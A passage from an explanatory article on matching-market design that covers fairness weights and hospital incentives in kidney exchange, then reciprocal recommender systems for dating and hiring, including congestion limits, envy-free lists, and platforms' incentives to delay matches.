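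In theory, the price of fairness should be lower. For very large pools without chains, Dickerson and colleagues proved that the loss is at most 2/33, or about 6%, and this limit falls to about 1.5% with American blood groups. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) puts the loss in large pools typically below 1%. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) summarises work showing that chains reduce the theoretical loss further, eventually to zero. The real pools of 2010–2013 contained a couple of hundred pairs at most, which probably explains much of the difference. A larger pool offers more ways to fit in a hard-to-match patient without displacing anyone.

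A softer rule multiplies the weight of each highly sensitised patient by 1 + β. With β = 0.5, the swap between pairs 1 and 4 scores 2.5, and the exchange still chooses the three-way cycle. With β = 1.5, the swap scores 3.5 and the exchange chooses it instead. So β sets how many ordinary transplants the exchange would give up for one priority transplant, and a committee can debate its value openly.

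Strict priority reduced the expected benefit much more when Dickerson and colleagues assumed that some matches were far more likely to fall through than others. In some runs it eliminated nearly all the expected benefit, because it forced the software to include matches for highly sensitised patients even when those matches were very unlikely to go ahead.

Even so, the harm is probably smaller than a single run suggests. An easily matched patient who misses out this week has a good chance next month, whereas a highly sensitised patient may wait years for another compatible donor. This argument fails for patients who can't wait. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) found that priority for sensitised patients can conflict with priority for time-critical ones, and that putting the time-critical patients first has an advantage in the standard model. A moderate β therefore seems easier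 to defend than strict priority.

### Weights from public judgment

Freedman and colleagues tested a way to derive the weights from the views of ordinary people, rather than leaving the choice to a committee alone. Their participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

The researchers first asked 100 people to name patient characteristics that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and others that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. Having dependents, such as young children, came fourth with 18 and 5, and the researchers dropped it.

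They then created eight imaginary patients by combining two versions of each of the three leading characteristics. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
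| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks patient i over patient j with probability pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the patients' scores. For the top two patients, the probability of picking the higher-scored one is 1 ÷ 1.236, or 81%.

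Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their software first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the highest-scoring plan that achieved it. It would never select the swap between pairs 1 and 4 over the three-way cycle, however high patient 4's score was. They had good reason to limit the scores this way, because nobody in the survey had compared saving one person with saving two.

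In 20 simulations of five years each, the exchange matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Without the scores, it matched all eight types of patient at about the same rate, but with them it matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs with a group O patient or a group AB donor, which are the hardest to match. The public's low opinion of 70-year-old heavy drinkers greatly reduced the chance of a match for those with group O blood, but had almost no effect on those in pairs with an easier combination of blood groups.

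The sizes of the scores barely affected the results, which were almost the same when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). This weakens the objection that the scores measure agreement rather than importance. Even if 81% of people would pick one patient over another, saving the first isn't necessarily four times as valuable.

Other objections are more serious. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may not represent the public, knew little about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, and saw profiles with only two ages. They didn't recommend using these weights on real patients, and said that patients, donors and surgeons should help set any weights used in practice. They also warn that human judgments are inconsistent and biased, and that leaving race out of the profiles doesn't remove subtler forms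 of bias.

The survey also can't show why people gave lower priority to heavy drinkers. Some may have thought the kidney would fail sooner, a question doctors could answer better. Others may have thought drinkers deserved a kidney less. Dworkin's objection to external preferences seems to apply here, because a patient's chances would depend partly on what strangers think of people like them.

Leaving ties alone isn't neutral either, because arbitrary details of the software then determine who gets a kidney. A lottery would treat tied patients equally, which is the kind of fairness Diamond had in mind when he defended the coin toss. Public weights are justified only if some differences between patients matter enough to override equal chances. Expected years of life might matter that much, but past drinking, apart from its medical effects, probably doesn't.

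### Hospitals that keep their easy pairs

Patients usually enter an exchange through their hospital, which can also arrange swaps among its own patients. Suppose pairs 1 and 4 belong to one hospital, and pairs 2 and 3 to another. If the first hospital enters both of its pairs, the exchange selects the three-way cycle, and only one of that hospital's patients gets a kidney. If the hospital performs the swap itself, both of its patients get kidneys, but the total number of transplants falls from three to two.

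Hospitals are therefore principals too, and an exchange has to give them a reason to take part. Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, considered guaranteeing each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. With cycles of up to three pairs, this guarantee could halve the total number of transplants in the worst case, but in their simulations it hardly reduced the total. The figures below are for 16 hospitals with an average of 10 pairs each.

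| What hospitals and the exchange do | Average number of transplants |
|---|---|
| Hospitals enter everyone, and the exchange maximises the total | 88.8 |
| Hospitals enter everyone, and each has the guarantee | 88.1 |
| Hospitals do all the internal swaps they can and enter the rest | 76.9 |

Even with the guarantee, a hospital may do better by not entering all its pairs. It could enter its hard-to-match patients, hold back a pair with a valuable O donor, and later use that donor for a patient the exchange had left out. Roth and fellow economists Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver had already proved that no rule can give every hospital the guarantee, use every opportunity for another transplant, and be strategy-proof.

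Ashlagi and Roth instead proposed a lottery that rewards hospitals for entering easy pairs. Suppose there are three easy pairs, each with a type A patient and a type O donor, and six hard pairs, each with a type O patient and a type A donor. One hospital has one easy pair and two hard ones. If it enters the easy pair, one of its hard pairs is guaranteed a match and the other has a 60% chance, which is the chance that at least one of the two would have been matched if the hospital had held the easy pair back. The hospital can then expect 2.60 transplants, compared with 2.53 from holding back. In large pools of moderately sized hospitals, entering all its pairs is close to the best policy for each hospital if the others do the same.

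American data suggest the problem was large. Agarwal and colleagues found that 62% of kidney exchange transplants between 2008 and 2014 took place within a single hospital, outside the three national exchanges. In those transplants, 22.8% of O donors gave to patients who weren't group O, compared with 6.5% at the National Kidney Registry. Almost none of these within-hospital patients were highly sensitised, so need can't explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this fragmentation prevented at least 240 transplants a year, and perhaps 500, when about 800 took place annually.

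Part of the cause was how hospitals were rewarded. An easy pair, with an O donor and a patient of another blood group who wasn't highly sensitised, had an 80% chance of a match at the Registry, but its arrival made about 1.34 additional transplants possible. A hospital with two such pairs could do two transplants itself, or enter the pairs and expect 1.6 for its own patients, even though entering them would have produced nearly three in total.

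Agarwal and colleagues proposed a points system for hospitals. When a pair gets its transplant, its hospital would spend one point and earn points equal to the number of transplants the pair adds divided by its chance of a match. An easy pair would earn 1.34 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.7 points, leaving its hospital about 0.7 ahead. A hard-to-match pair adds only about 0.05 transplants and has a 36% chance of a match, so it would earn about 0.1 points, leaving its hospital about 0.9 behind. Hospitals couldn't let their balances fall too far below zero, so they would need to enter easy pairs to get their hard ones matched. Awarding points only after a transplant would also remove the temptation to enter sham pairs.

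### Remedies and current practice

Exchanges have tried cruder rewards. When a hospital supplied an altruistic donor, American exchanges commonly gave it a kidney for one of its patients who had no donor. UNOS awarded 75 points to matches within the same hospital, partly to reassure hospitals that wanted to keep their own swaps. Sandholm and colleagues tested larger bonuses on 15 past runs, and the largest, 9,999,999 points, forces the software to select those matches. Forcing them protects the hospital but can lock in the inefficient swaps that the exchange exists to avoid. In 2015 the national transplant network (OPTN) still warned in *KPD Priority Points* that hospitals might withhold the easy-to-match pairs that hard-to-match patients needed.

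The National Kidney Registry's *2020 Q4 NKRQuarterlyReport* (2021) ranked hospitals by their "liquidity contribution" and counted the match offers that these contributions had produced during the year. The Registry also rewards people who donate before their intended recipient needs a kidney. These donors can earn a voucher for that person, and voucher holders come ahead of patients in ordinary pairs, according to the Registry's *Kidney Matching Tips*. This may bring in more donors, but it makes a patient's place in the queue depend partly on someone else's donation.

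Britain, the Netherlands and Canada require hospitals to use a single national programme. The British programme matches pairs every three months, while the Registry, as Agarwal and colleagues described it, ran its software daily. Frequent matching shortens waits but gives the software fewer new pairs to combine each time. The Registry's weights favour patients and donors who are unlikely to find another match, but they typically only break ties between plans with the same number of transplants.

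A mandate in the United States might recover most of the lost transplants, and two or three large exchanges would do almost as well as one. But using a national exchange costs hospitals money and takes staff time. If the law banned internal swaps without compensating hospitals, some might stop arranging exchanges altogether. Agarwal and colleagues therefore favoured better rewards and subsidies if a mandate was politically impossible.

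Machine learning seems to play little part in kidney exchange. The software that selects the cycles optimises a stated formula and doesn't need to learn from data. Researchers have built models that predict how long a transplanted kidney will last, but *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that their use in kidney allocation remains limited. The most natural use of machine learning within exchanges would be to estimate each transplant's chance of going ahead. Such a model could do harm if it learned that planned transplants for a certain hospital's patients often fall through, and the software then stopped matching those patients without anyone noticing.

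### What dating and hiring can borrow

The price of fairness is probably the most useful idea to borrow from kidney exchange. A dating service that wanted to help users who get few replies could rerun last month's recommendations under a rule that favors them and estimate how many mutual matches it would lose. Choosing what to count would be harder than in kidney exchange, because two dates can differ enormously in value. Transplants also differ, but counting each as one is a reasonable start.

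The hospital problem also arises elsewhere, for example with recruitment agencies. An agency with many candidates can place its strongest privately and give the shared platform only those it can't place. A platform that counts only successful placements will under-reward agencies for submitting the candidates who would make it useful to everyone else.

Public weights carry over much less well to dating, because giving someone priority burdens different people. When a kidney exchange moves a highly sensitised patient up, donors give a kidney either way, and the disadvantage falls on other patients. If a dating service moves Sam up Maya's list, some of the burden falls on Maya. A survey of the public could reasonably help decide which patient should get a kidney, but it would be a poor basis for choosing whom Maya dates.

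A dating service has more room to apply public priorities when it breaks ties. Exact ties are rare in dating, but predictions of attraction are so rough that many of Maya's possible matches are effectively tied. Among those, the service could favor people who have had the fewest chances lately, and Maya would probably lose very little.

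## Recommending people to people

A kidney exchange gives each patient at most one donor. Dating and hiring services more often show each user a list of people and leave the choice to the user. A reciprocal recommender is software that builds such lists and succeeds only when the interest is mutual. For Sam, it typically works like this:

1. It predicts how likely he is to say yes to each woman.
2. It predicts how likely each woman is to say yes to him.
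3. It combines the two predictions into one score per woman and sorts his list by that score.

The formula in step 3 can change the order. Suppose Sam would say yes to Ines with probability 0.9 and she would say yes to him with probability 0.1, while Sam and Joan would each say yes to each other with probability 0.4.

| Score | Ines | Joan | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's interest alone | 0.90 | 0.40 | Ines |
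| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.40 | Ines |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.16 | Joan |
| Harmonic mean, 2ab ÷ (a + b) | 0.18 | 0.40 | Joan |

As with Maya and Ruth earlier, the product is the chance that both people say yes, so it suits a service that wants as many matches as possible. The harmonic mean favours balanced pairs more strongly. It ranks 0.5 and 0.5 above 0.9 and 0.3, although the second pair is slightly more likely to match (27% against 25%). The product also keeps Sam's list in the right order if a model underestimates every woman's interest by half, while the harmonic mean may not.

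Real services add further predictions. CoupLink is a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service multiplies four probabilities: that the man logs in, that he likes the woman's profile, that she logs in, and that she likes him back. In simulations with CoupLink's data, sorting by this product gave men 0.123 mutual likes a day, compared with 0.040 when sorting by the man's interest alone, even though men sent fewer likes.

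### Whose taste should make the list

In Shi and Zhang (2019), in *Your Preference or Mine?*, a large American dating site tested this choice on real users. The researchers randomly assigned 5,559 men and 5,196 women to one of four lists of up to 100 people, which the site refreshed daily:

- people resembling those the user had visited or written to, under the title "People you might prefer";
- people resembling those who had visited or written to the user, under the title "People who might prefer you";
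- people resembling those with whom the user had exchanged visits and messages, under a title that mentioned both preferences;
- popular users in random order, as a control.

Over the following week, all three personalised lists led people to send more messages than the control list did, with no clear difference between the three. Shi and Zhang also counted matches, defined as conversations that lasted three rounds. For a given number of messages, the lists based on the other side's taste or on mutual taste raised matches by more than twice as much as the list based on the user's own taste. The own-taste list's effect on matches was too small to distinguish from zero.

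The mutual list did no better than the list based only on the other side's taste. This makes sense, because users already apply their own taste when they choose whom to write to, but they know much less about who would answer.

The experiment can't separate the effect of better lists from the effect of their titles. Users who knew that a list contained people who might prefer them wrote to less popular people on it, whereas users whose list was based on their own tastes favoured the more popular ones. Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment that changed only the information users had. Some users of a dating platform could see for free who liked them, which was normally a paid feature. They ended up with partners less similar to themselves, and the researchers' model suggests that the market became more efficient.

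### A hundred men and the same five women

Good predictions for each user can still produce a bad market. Suppose a service has 100 men and 100 women and shows each man five women. Five of the women each have a 30% chance of a mutual yes with any man, and the other 95 each have a 20% chance. If the service picks the best list for each man separately, every man sees the same five women.

| | Every man sees the same five women | Every woman appears on five lists |
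|---|---|---|
| Expected mutual yeses | 150 | 102.5 |
| Per popular woman | 30 | 1.5 |
| Per other woman | 0 | 1 |
| First dates, if each woman has time for one | 5 | About 68 |

Even though all the predictions are correct, giving each man his best list leaves 95 men without a date. Economists call this kind of waste congestion. It also harms the women, since five of them have 30 men to answer and the other 95 have nobody. If a service reported only mutual yeses, the crowded version would look almost 50% better.

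Sekiya and colleagues propose a measure called effective dates to correct for this. It assumes that a woman with several mutual likes on one day picks one of the men at random and pursues only him. If a man has a mutual like with her and k other men do too, his chance is 1 ÷ (k + 1). Averaging over the likely values of k gives each mutual like a weight of

(1 − e^(−μ)) ÷ μ,

where μ is the number of mutual likes she can expect that day. The weight is about 0.95 when μ is 0.1, 0.63 when μ is 1 and 0.03 when μ is 30. Adding up the weights for all her mutual likes gives 1 − e^(−μ), which is roughly her chance of having at least one. So the measure in effect counts the women who get any mutual like, and it gives no credit for a second. That is probably too harsh, since people can hold two conversations and don't choose between them at random, but it is closer to the truth than treating the thirtieth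 like as equal to the first.

### A limit on expected likes

CoupLink's software has to choose many women for each man and many men for each woman, which is a many-to-many matching problem. Deferred acceptance can solve it if each woman has a limit on how many men's lists she appears on. But a woman notices likes and never learns how many lists she is on, so Sekiya and colleagues instead limited her predicted number of mutual likes. They call this method exposure-constrained deferred acceptance.

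The software can skip the proposals, because the chance of a mutual like is the same for both people in a pair. It goes through the pairs from the highest chance to the lowest and accepts each one if the man has space on his list and the woman is below her limit. Suppose a woman's limit is 1.5 and the men's chances with her are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 (real chances are far lower). She goes on the first two men's lists, which brings her total to 1.3. Adding the third man's chance would bring it to 1.7, so the software shows her to him with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or one half.

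The researchers simulated this with data on about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, where each man saw up to 65 women a day.

| Method | Mutual likes per man per day | Effective dates per man per day | Men with a mutual like | Women with a mutual like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by the chance of a mutual like | 0.123 | 0.058 | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| CoupLink's existing system | 0.118 | 0.058 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
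| Limit of 140 lists per woman | 0.103 | 0.061 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Limit of 1.5 expected mutual likes per woman | 0.093 | 0.062 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Compared with the existing system, the limit on expected likes reduced mutual likes by 21% and raised effective dates by 7%. On a given day, a larger share of women and a smaller share of men had a mutual like. CoupLink tracks both shares, partly because they affect whether users stay. Whether men are better off depends on how little a like from a very busy woman is worth to them.

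Loose limits worked best. In a smaller simulated market of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a limit of 40 lists per woman increased effective dates by about 5%, while a limit of 25 did not increase them because it blocked too many promising pairs.

### The CoupLink trial

From 13 to 26 January 2026, CoupLink used the new method in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept its old system in Kansai and Tokai. A random draw decided which area got the new method. In the trial's registration, which has the same title as the paper, Komatsu (2026) expected the trial to cover 4,438 men and 11,685 women in Kanto, and 2,342 men and 9,122 women in the comparison area.

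Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes a day on average, relative to the comparison area. But there was no clear change in effective dates or in the share of women with a mutual like, and messages fell slightly.

Sekiya and colleagues then left out the top 0.1% of daily records, which came from women with exceptionally high predicted rates. Among everyone else, effective dates rose by 0.003 per man per day, the share of women with a mutual like rose by half a percentage point, and messages stayed the same. Before the trial, the excluded group had received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto. The score used then was based on mutual likes, so it gave the most exposure to these women, who liked men back unusually often, even though their mutual likes led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did.

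The abstract's claim that the experiment "confirms these effects in practice" is stronger than the results support. The clearest gains appear only after excluding the women the method was designed to affect most. The trial covered just two areas, so anything else that changed in one of them during those two weeks would look like an effect of the software, and the researchers call their significance tests suggestive. The trial is fairly good evidence that the method spread likes more widely, but it shows no sign that the method led to more conversation.

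### Equal exposure and envy

A limit protects women from too much exposure, but doesn't ensure that anyone gets enough. Exposure depends on where a person ranks as well as how many lists they appear on, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Researchers often assume that a user looks at the person in position k with probability 1/k, so second place gets half the exposure of first. Equal exposure would give every man the same total exposure across all the women's lists, and every woman the same total across the men's.

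*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) uses a different standard, envy-freeness. A man envies another man if he would expect more matches from the other man's places in the women's lists than from his own. The lists are envy-free if nobody envies anyone on their own side. Because envy here is calculated from expected matches, a user can envy someone without knowing they exist.

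Suppose Omar and Leo both like Ruth, who would certainly say yes to Omar and would say yes to Leo with probability 0.8. The second person on her list gets half the exposure of the first. If Omar always comes first, the expected number of matches is 1 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4, but Leo envies Omar because first place would double his own chance of a match from 0.4 to 0.8. If a coin toss decides the order each time, each man has an average exposure of 0.75 and neither envies the other. The expected number of matches falls slightly, to 0.75 + (0.75 × 0.8) = 1.35.

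Now suppose Leo has no interest in Ruth. Equal exposure would still give him first place half the time, which helps nobody and hurts Omar. Envy-freeness allows Omar to always come first, since Leo wouldn't benefit from the place. Envy-freeness doesn't guarantee equal results either. A man whom almost no woman would accept may envy nobody, because other men's places wouldn't help him much.

### Nash welfare as a way to build lists

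Tomita and Yokoyama's method starts from the fact that the women's lists determine the men's opportunities, and the men's lists determine the women's. It alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the men's lists fixed and adjust the women's lists to raise the product of all the men's expected matches.
2. Keep the women's lists fixed and adjust the men's lists to raise the product of all the women's expected matches.

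The steps repeat until the lists settle. Because each side has its own product, a larger side doesn't outweigh a smaller one. The lists are partly random, so almost everyone can have some chance of a match, which largely keeps zeros out of the products.

If users look only at the top person on each list, lists that are best for both products are envy-free. With longer lists, they are nearly envy-free, as long as every user has enough others with similar prospects.

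The researchers simulated markets with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, where a person can have several matches, and compared this method with one that aims for the most matches. They varied how much people agreed about who was attractive, from 0 (tastes are independent) to 1 (everyone agrees). Each market has 8,000 possible cases of one person envying another.

| Agreement about who is attractive | Matches, highest-total method | Matches, Nash method | Loss | Cases of envy, highest-total method | Cases of envy, Nash method |
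|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136.4 | 136.0 | 0.3% | 21 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 107.9 | 105.6 | 2% | 84 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 6% | 738 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 12% | 2,465 | 2.1 |

Fair recommendations lead to only slightly fewer matches when tastes differ, but the loss grows when everyone wants the same people. With preferences estimated from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform, the Nash method reduced matches by 19% and cases of envy from 765 to 45. With data from speed-dating events, it produced 27% fewer matches than the best alternative.

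The real losses are probably smaller than these. The model counts every match in full, however many a popular user already has, so some of the lost matches are ones nobody would have had time for. But all the results come from simulations, and even the faster version of the method took about 200 seconds for a few hundred users, while large platforms have millions.

An operator can also compromise by maximising the sum of u^α for each side, where u is a user's expected number of matches. When α is 1, this sum is the total number of matches, and as α approaches 0, the approach becomes the Nash method. On the speed-dating data, setting α to 0.2 instead of using the Nash method recovered about 17 of the 48 lost matches but raised the number of cases of envy from 35 to 376.

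### What MODE changes

Spreading exposure can make a user's own list worse. If the software moves a promising woman down Sam's list to give other women a chance, or to spare her another message, he could object that the service has put other users' interests ahead of his. *MODE* (Tomita, 2026), a conference paper, starts from this complaint. It separates the direct effect on a user, which comes from the user's own list, from the indirect effect, which comes from the lists that competitors see. Lists are mutually optimal in direct effects if no user could expect more matches from a different list, given everyone else's lists.

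Tomita describes the method for job candidates who apply to employers:

1. Start with any set of lists.
2. For each candidate and employer, estimate how many stronger applicants the employer will hear from, and so how likely it is to look at this candidate.
3. Multiply that chance by the candidate's interest in the job and by the employer's interest in the candidate.
4. Sort each candidate's list by the result, and repeat from step 2 with the new lists.
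5. Stop when the lists no longer change. If they start to go round in a circle, keep the set with the most expected matches.

The same calculation applies to dating. Suppose a popular woman would say yes to Sam 40% of the time if she read his message, but she gets so many messages that she would read his only 10% of the time. Ruth would say yes 20% of the time if she read his message, and she would read it 80% of the time. Sam's chance of a yes is 4% with the popular woman and 16% with Ruth, so if he likes them equally, it is in his own interest for Ruth to rank higher on his list. MODE therefore reduces congestion without giving anyone a worse list.

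MODE appears to reduce the number of matches only slightly, if at all. In simulations with strong agreement about who was attractive, it produced the most matches of the methods tested. With data on 1,000 users of each gender from a dating platform, it produced over 10% more matches than the other methods fast enough to run at that size. With 200 of each, it did slightly worse than two much slower methods. In the simulations, about one candidate in ten could still have had a better list, but the possible gains were tiny.

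However, Tomita didn't compare MODE with the Nash method or count cases of envy. The standard applies only to the lists people are shown, not to their places in other people's lists, so a woman ranked last in every man's best list has no complaint under it.

### Why fewer candidates can help both sides

*Competing by Restricting Choice* (Hanna Halaburda, Mikołaj Piskorski and Pınar Yıldırım, 2018) argues that giving users more candidates also gives them more rivals, so a longer list is not necessarily better. In the paper's model, each person sees several candidates and can make an offer to only one. Suppose everyone sees ten candidates, and each candidate is equally likely to be the favourite. A person's favourite is probably a very good fit, but has only a one in ten chance of picking that person back. If everyone sees two, the favourite is probably a worse fit, but the chance rises to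 one in two.

People who badly want a partner therefore do better on a service that restricts everybody's choice, while those who are content to be single may prefer one that offers more. This explains how two services with different prices can coexist. The limit has to apply to both sides, because if only Sam's list shrank, he would have less choice but just as many rivals. The argument is weaker for apps where people can freely like dozens of profiles, although their time for dates is still limited.

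Less information about each candidate may help for a similar reason. In *Mr. Right or Mr. Best*, Shen, Dang and Zhang (2024) studied a dating site where users could write to someone after seeing either a short or a long profile. Messages based on the short profile were more likely to lead to a match. The researchers suggest that the extra detail drew users towards candidates who were less likely to be interested in them. Users decided when to read more, so the two kinds of message may have differed in other ways, though the researchers tested several such explanations and rejected them.

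### Standards change with the list

People's chances of saying yes depend on who else they expect to see, though the methods above treat those chances as fixed. Suppose Maya meets one man a week, each worth either 4 or 8 to her, and each week of waiting takes 1 off the value of whoever she ends up with. If half the men are 8s, she waits two weeks for one on average, so waiting is worth 8 − 2 = 6 and she turns down the 4s. If only a fifth are 8s, waiting is worth 8 − 5 = 3, so she accepts a 4. If the operator then raised the share of 8s from a fifth to a half, she would start rejecting men she used to accept. *Platform Design in Curated Dating Markets* (Rios and Torrico, 2023) cites evidence of something like this on a real app, where users who had recently had more matches liked fewer profiles.

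*Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Nicole Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies how an operator should direct meetings between users. Showing someone better candidates raises their standards, which can leave their other candidates with nobody. The paper proposes dividing the types of user into small separate groups whose members meet only each other. This limits choice but guarantees at least a quarter of the highest possible total welfare even in the worst case, so a typical result could be much better.

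Ikegami (2026), in *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms*, considers the people who remain after each round of matching. If a service pairs the best matches first, everyone else has worse options left. They lower their standards, so the match rate can stay high while the prospects of future users decline. Ikegami therefore proposes maximising the value to all users of being able to keep searching, and applies this to a month of data on 1,132 doctors and 2,446 short-term medical jobs.

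This result counts against limiting choice, because the largest gains came from showing doctors more jobs. When Ikegami held the number of jobs each doctor saw at its actual level, the redesigned lists were no better than the existing market. But jobs on this platform last from a few hours to several days, and doctors soon come back for another. The model also assumes that two doctors rarely see the same job at the same time, which leaves out much of the congestion that limits are meant to prevent. For these reasons, the conclusion may hold for casual work but not for dating.

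### Which side should look first

Some services let only one side start. On Coffee Meets Bagel, for example, men review profiles first, and women then see only the men who liked them. Rios and Torrico simulated both having men go first and having women go first, using data from Houston users of an American dating app. In that data, men liked about 54% of the profiles they saw and women about 20%.

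The order in which men and women see profiles matters because some likes go unseen. Suppose 100 men and 100 women can each look at three profiles a day, and men like 54% of the profiles they see while women like 20%. If men go first, they send 300 × 0.54 = 162 likes. If women go first, they send 300 × 0.20 = 60. Either order would produce about 32 matches if every like were seen. But many of the men's likes go to the same women, who can look at only three each, so fewer likes go unseen when women go first.

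Rios and Torrico's simulations produced more matches when women started. They advise starting with the side that would leave fewer likes unanswered, which depends on how many people are on that side and how selective they are. When they raised women's rate of liking by more than about half, having men start produced more matches. Letting both sides start produced the most matches, up to about twice as many as when only women could start.

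The most efficient order may not suit the people who have to follow it. According to *So, Who Likes You?*, a study of another field experiment, social norms discourage women from making the first move, and men send many messages, mostly without success. Women showed the same reluctance under Bumble's former rule. A service could avoid much of this by letting women look through profiles first and then letting either person send the opening message. Women would still spend more time searching, and men would have less say over whom they see.

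### Attention that people can't use

The main objection to equal exposure is that much of it would be wasted. Suppose women say yes to Tom 30% of the time and to Sam 2% of the time. Each week the service shows Tom to 180 women and Sam to 20, so Tom can expect 54 yeses and Sam 0.4. If the service showed each man to 100 women, Tom could expect 30 and Sam 2. Tom would lose 24 yeses and Sam would gain 1.6, while about 78 more women would look at Sam's profile and reject it. Many women may also have come to the service to see popular profiles.

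There are several good replies. Tom doesn't have time for 30 dates a week, let alone 54, so he may lose nothing. Most of the women who can no longer say yes to him would never have received a reply anyway. And Sam's 2% is an average. There might be ten women who each have a 15% chance of saying yes to him. Showing him to them would produce an expected 1.5 yeses, almost as many as showing him to 80 more women at random. His rate may also be an underestimate if the service has shown him to few people and to the wrong ones.

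These replies support giving Sam better exposure, but not equal exposure. The objection still has force when the service has already found the women most likely to want him and few of them do. Showing him to more women would then take up their time without helping him. A guaranteed minimum of exposure for everyone, with a loose limit for the most popular, seems easier to defend than equal exposure. The minimum would give the service a fair chance to discover who likes Sam. It could count only women whose filters he meets, so Maya's age limit would still keep him off her list.

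## When the platform gains from a worse match

The methods above assume that the operator wants its users to find partners. But a company that charges by the month also has a reason to want them to stay single, because people who find a partner usually stop paying.

### What a faster match costs

Suppose a dating service charges a monthly fee f, each user has a chance p of leaving with a partner in any month, and N(p) new users join each month. The number of newcomers depends on p because a service that works well may attract more people. When arrivals balance departures, p × users = N(p), so the service has N(p) ÷ p users and a monthly income of

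f × N(p) ÷ p.

With a fee of $20, this gives:

| Chance of leaving with a partner each month | Newcomers a month | Users | Average stay | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 months | $80,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 months | $40,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 months | $80,000 |

The service gains from better matching only if the number of newcomers rises by a larger percentage than p does. For example, if p doubles, the service gains only if the number of newcomers more than doubles.

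In both of the first two rows, 1,000 people a month leave with a partner (a quarter of 4,000, or half of 2,000). So the better service has the same number of happy couples as the worse one who might bring in those newcomers by telling their friends, although its couples did get together sooner.

The formula leaves out users who quit without finding a partner. Suppose 5% of users find a partner each month and another 20% quit without one. With 1,000 newcomers a month, the service settles at 4,000 users, and 200 a month leave with a partner. If the share who find a partner doubles to 10%, the service settles at 3,333 users, and 333 a month leave with a partner. It needs 20% more newcomers to recover its income, and it has two-thirds more success stories to attract them. If better prospects also persuaded some people not to quit, it might need no extra newcomers.

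This version is probably closer to reality than the first table, which exaggerates a real conflict of interest. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) cites survey figures showing that three in ten Americans had tried dating apps but fewer than one in ten had found a serious relationship through them.

### How a monopolist could profit from mismatches

The operator could also charge more for a faster service. Two months at $40 bring in as much as four months at $20. Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, shows that a great deal depends on whether it can do this. The model works as follows:

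1. Each user has a type, a number for how desirable they are, and everyone agrees about it. If two people pair up, each gets a benefit equal to their two types multiplied together.
2. A single operator knows everyone's type. It sets a matching rule, which fixes how often users of each type meet users of every other type.
3. In each period, users pay a fee or put up with advertising, and then get one recommendation. A few drop out for unrelated reasons.
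4. Both people accept or refuse. They accept if the match is worth more to them than they could expect from searching further, after the cost of the search. If both accept, they leave together.
5. The operator chooses the rule that earns it the most when arrivals balance departures.

Suppose users are either "popular" (type 2) or "ordinary" (type 1), and each point of benefit is worth $100. A match between two popular users is then worth $400 to each of them, a mixed match $200, and a match between two ordinary users $100. Every month, 100 popular and 300 ordinary people join each side, and for simplicity nobody drops out. Pairing users of the same type gives the highest total benefit and is the only stable matching.

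If the operator can charge popular users $400 and ordinary users $100, it has no reason to delay anyone. It matches popular users with each other and ordinary users with each other in the first month, and takes the whole value of every match. Users get the right partners, but the fees leave them no better off than if they had not joined.

Now suppose the operator can't charge anyone more than $50 a month. Gieselmann points out that users may be unwilling to spend a large sum online at once, and that Apple's app store caps a single purchase at $999.99. Pairing like with like now earns very little, because everyone leaves after one payment. The operator earns more if only a quarter of the people it recommends to popular users are also popular. Popular users refuse the rest and wait four months on average, which costs them $200. They are just willing to pay this, because a popular partner is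 worth $200 more to them than an ordinary one. Half of the people recommended to ordinary users are popular and refuse them, so ordinary users wait two months and pay $100, which is all their eventual match is worth to them.

| Matching rule | Monthly fee | Popular users' average wait | Ordinary users' average wait | Monthly income from each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | $400 or $100, by type | 1 month | 1 month | $70,000 |
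| Like with like | $50 | 1 month | 1 month | $20,000 |
| Random | $50 | 2.7 months | 1.6 months | $37,300 |
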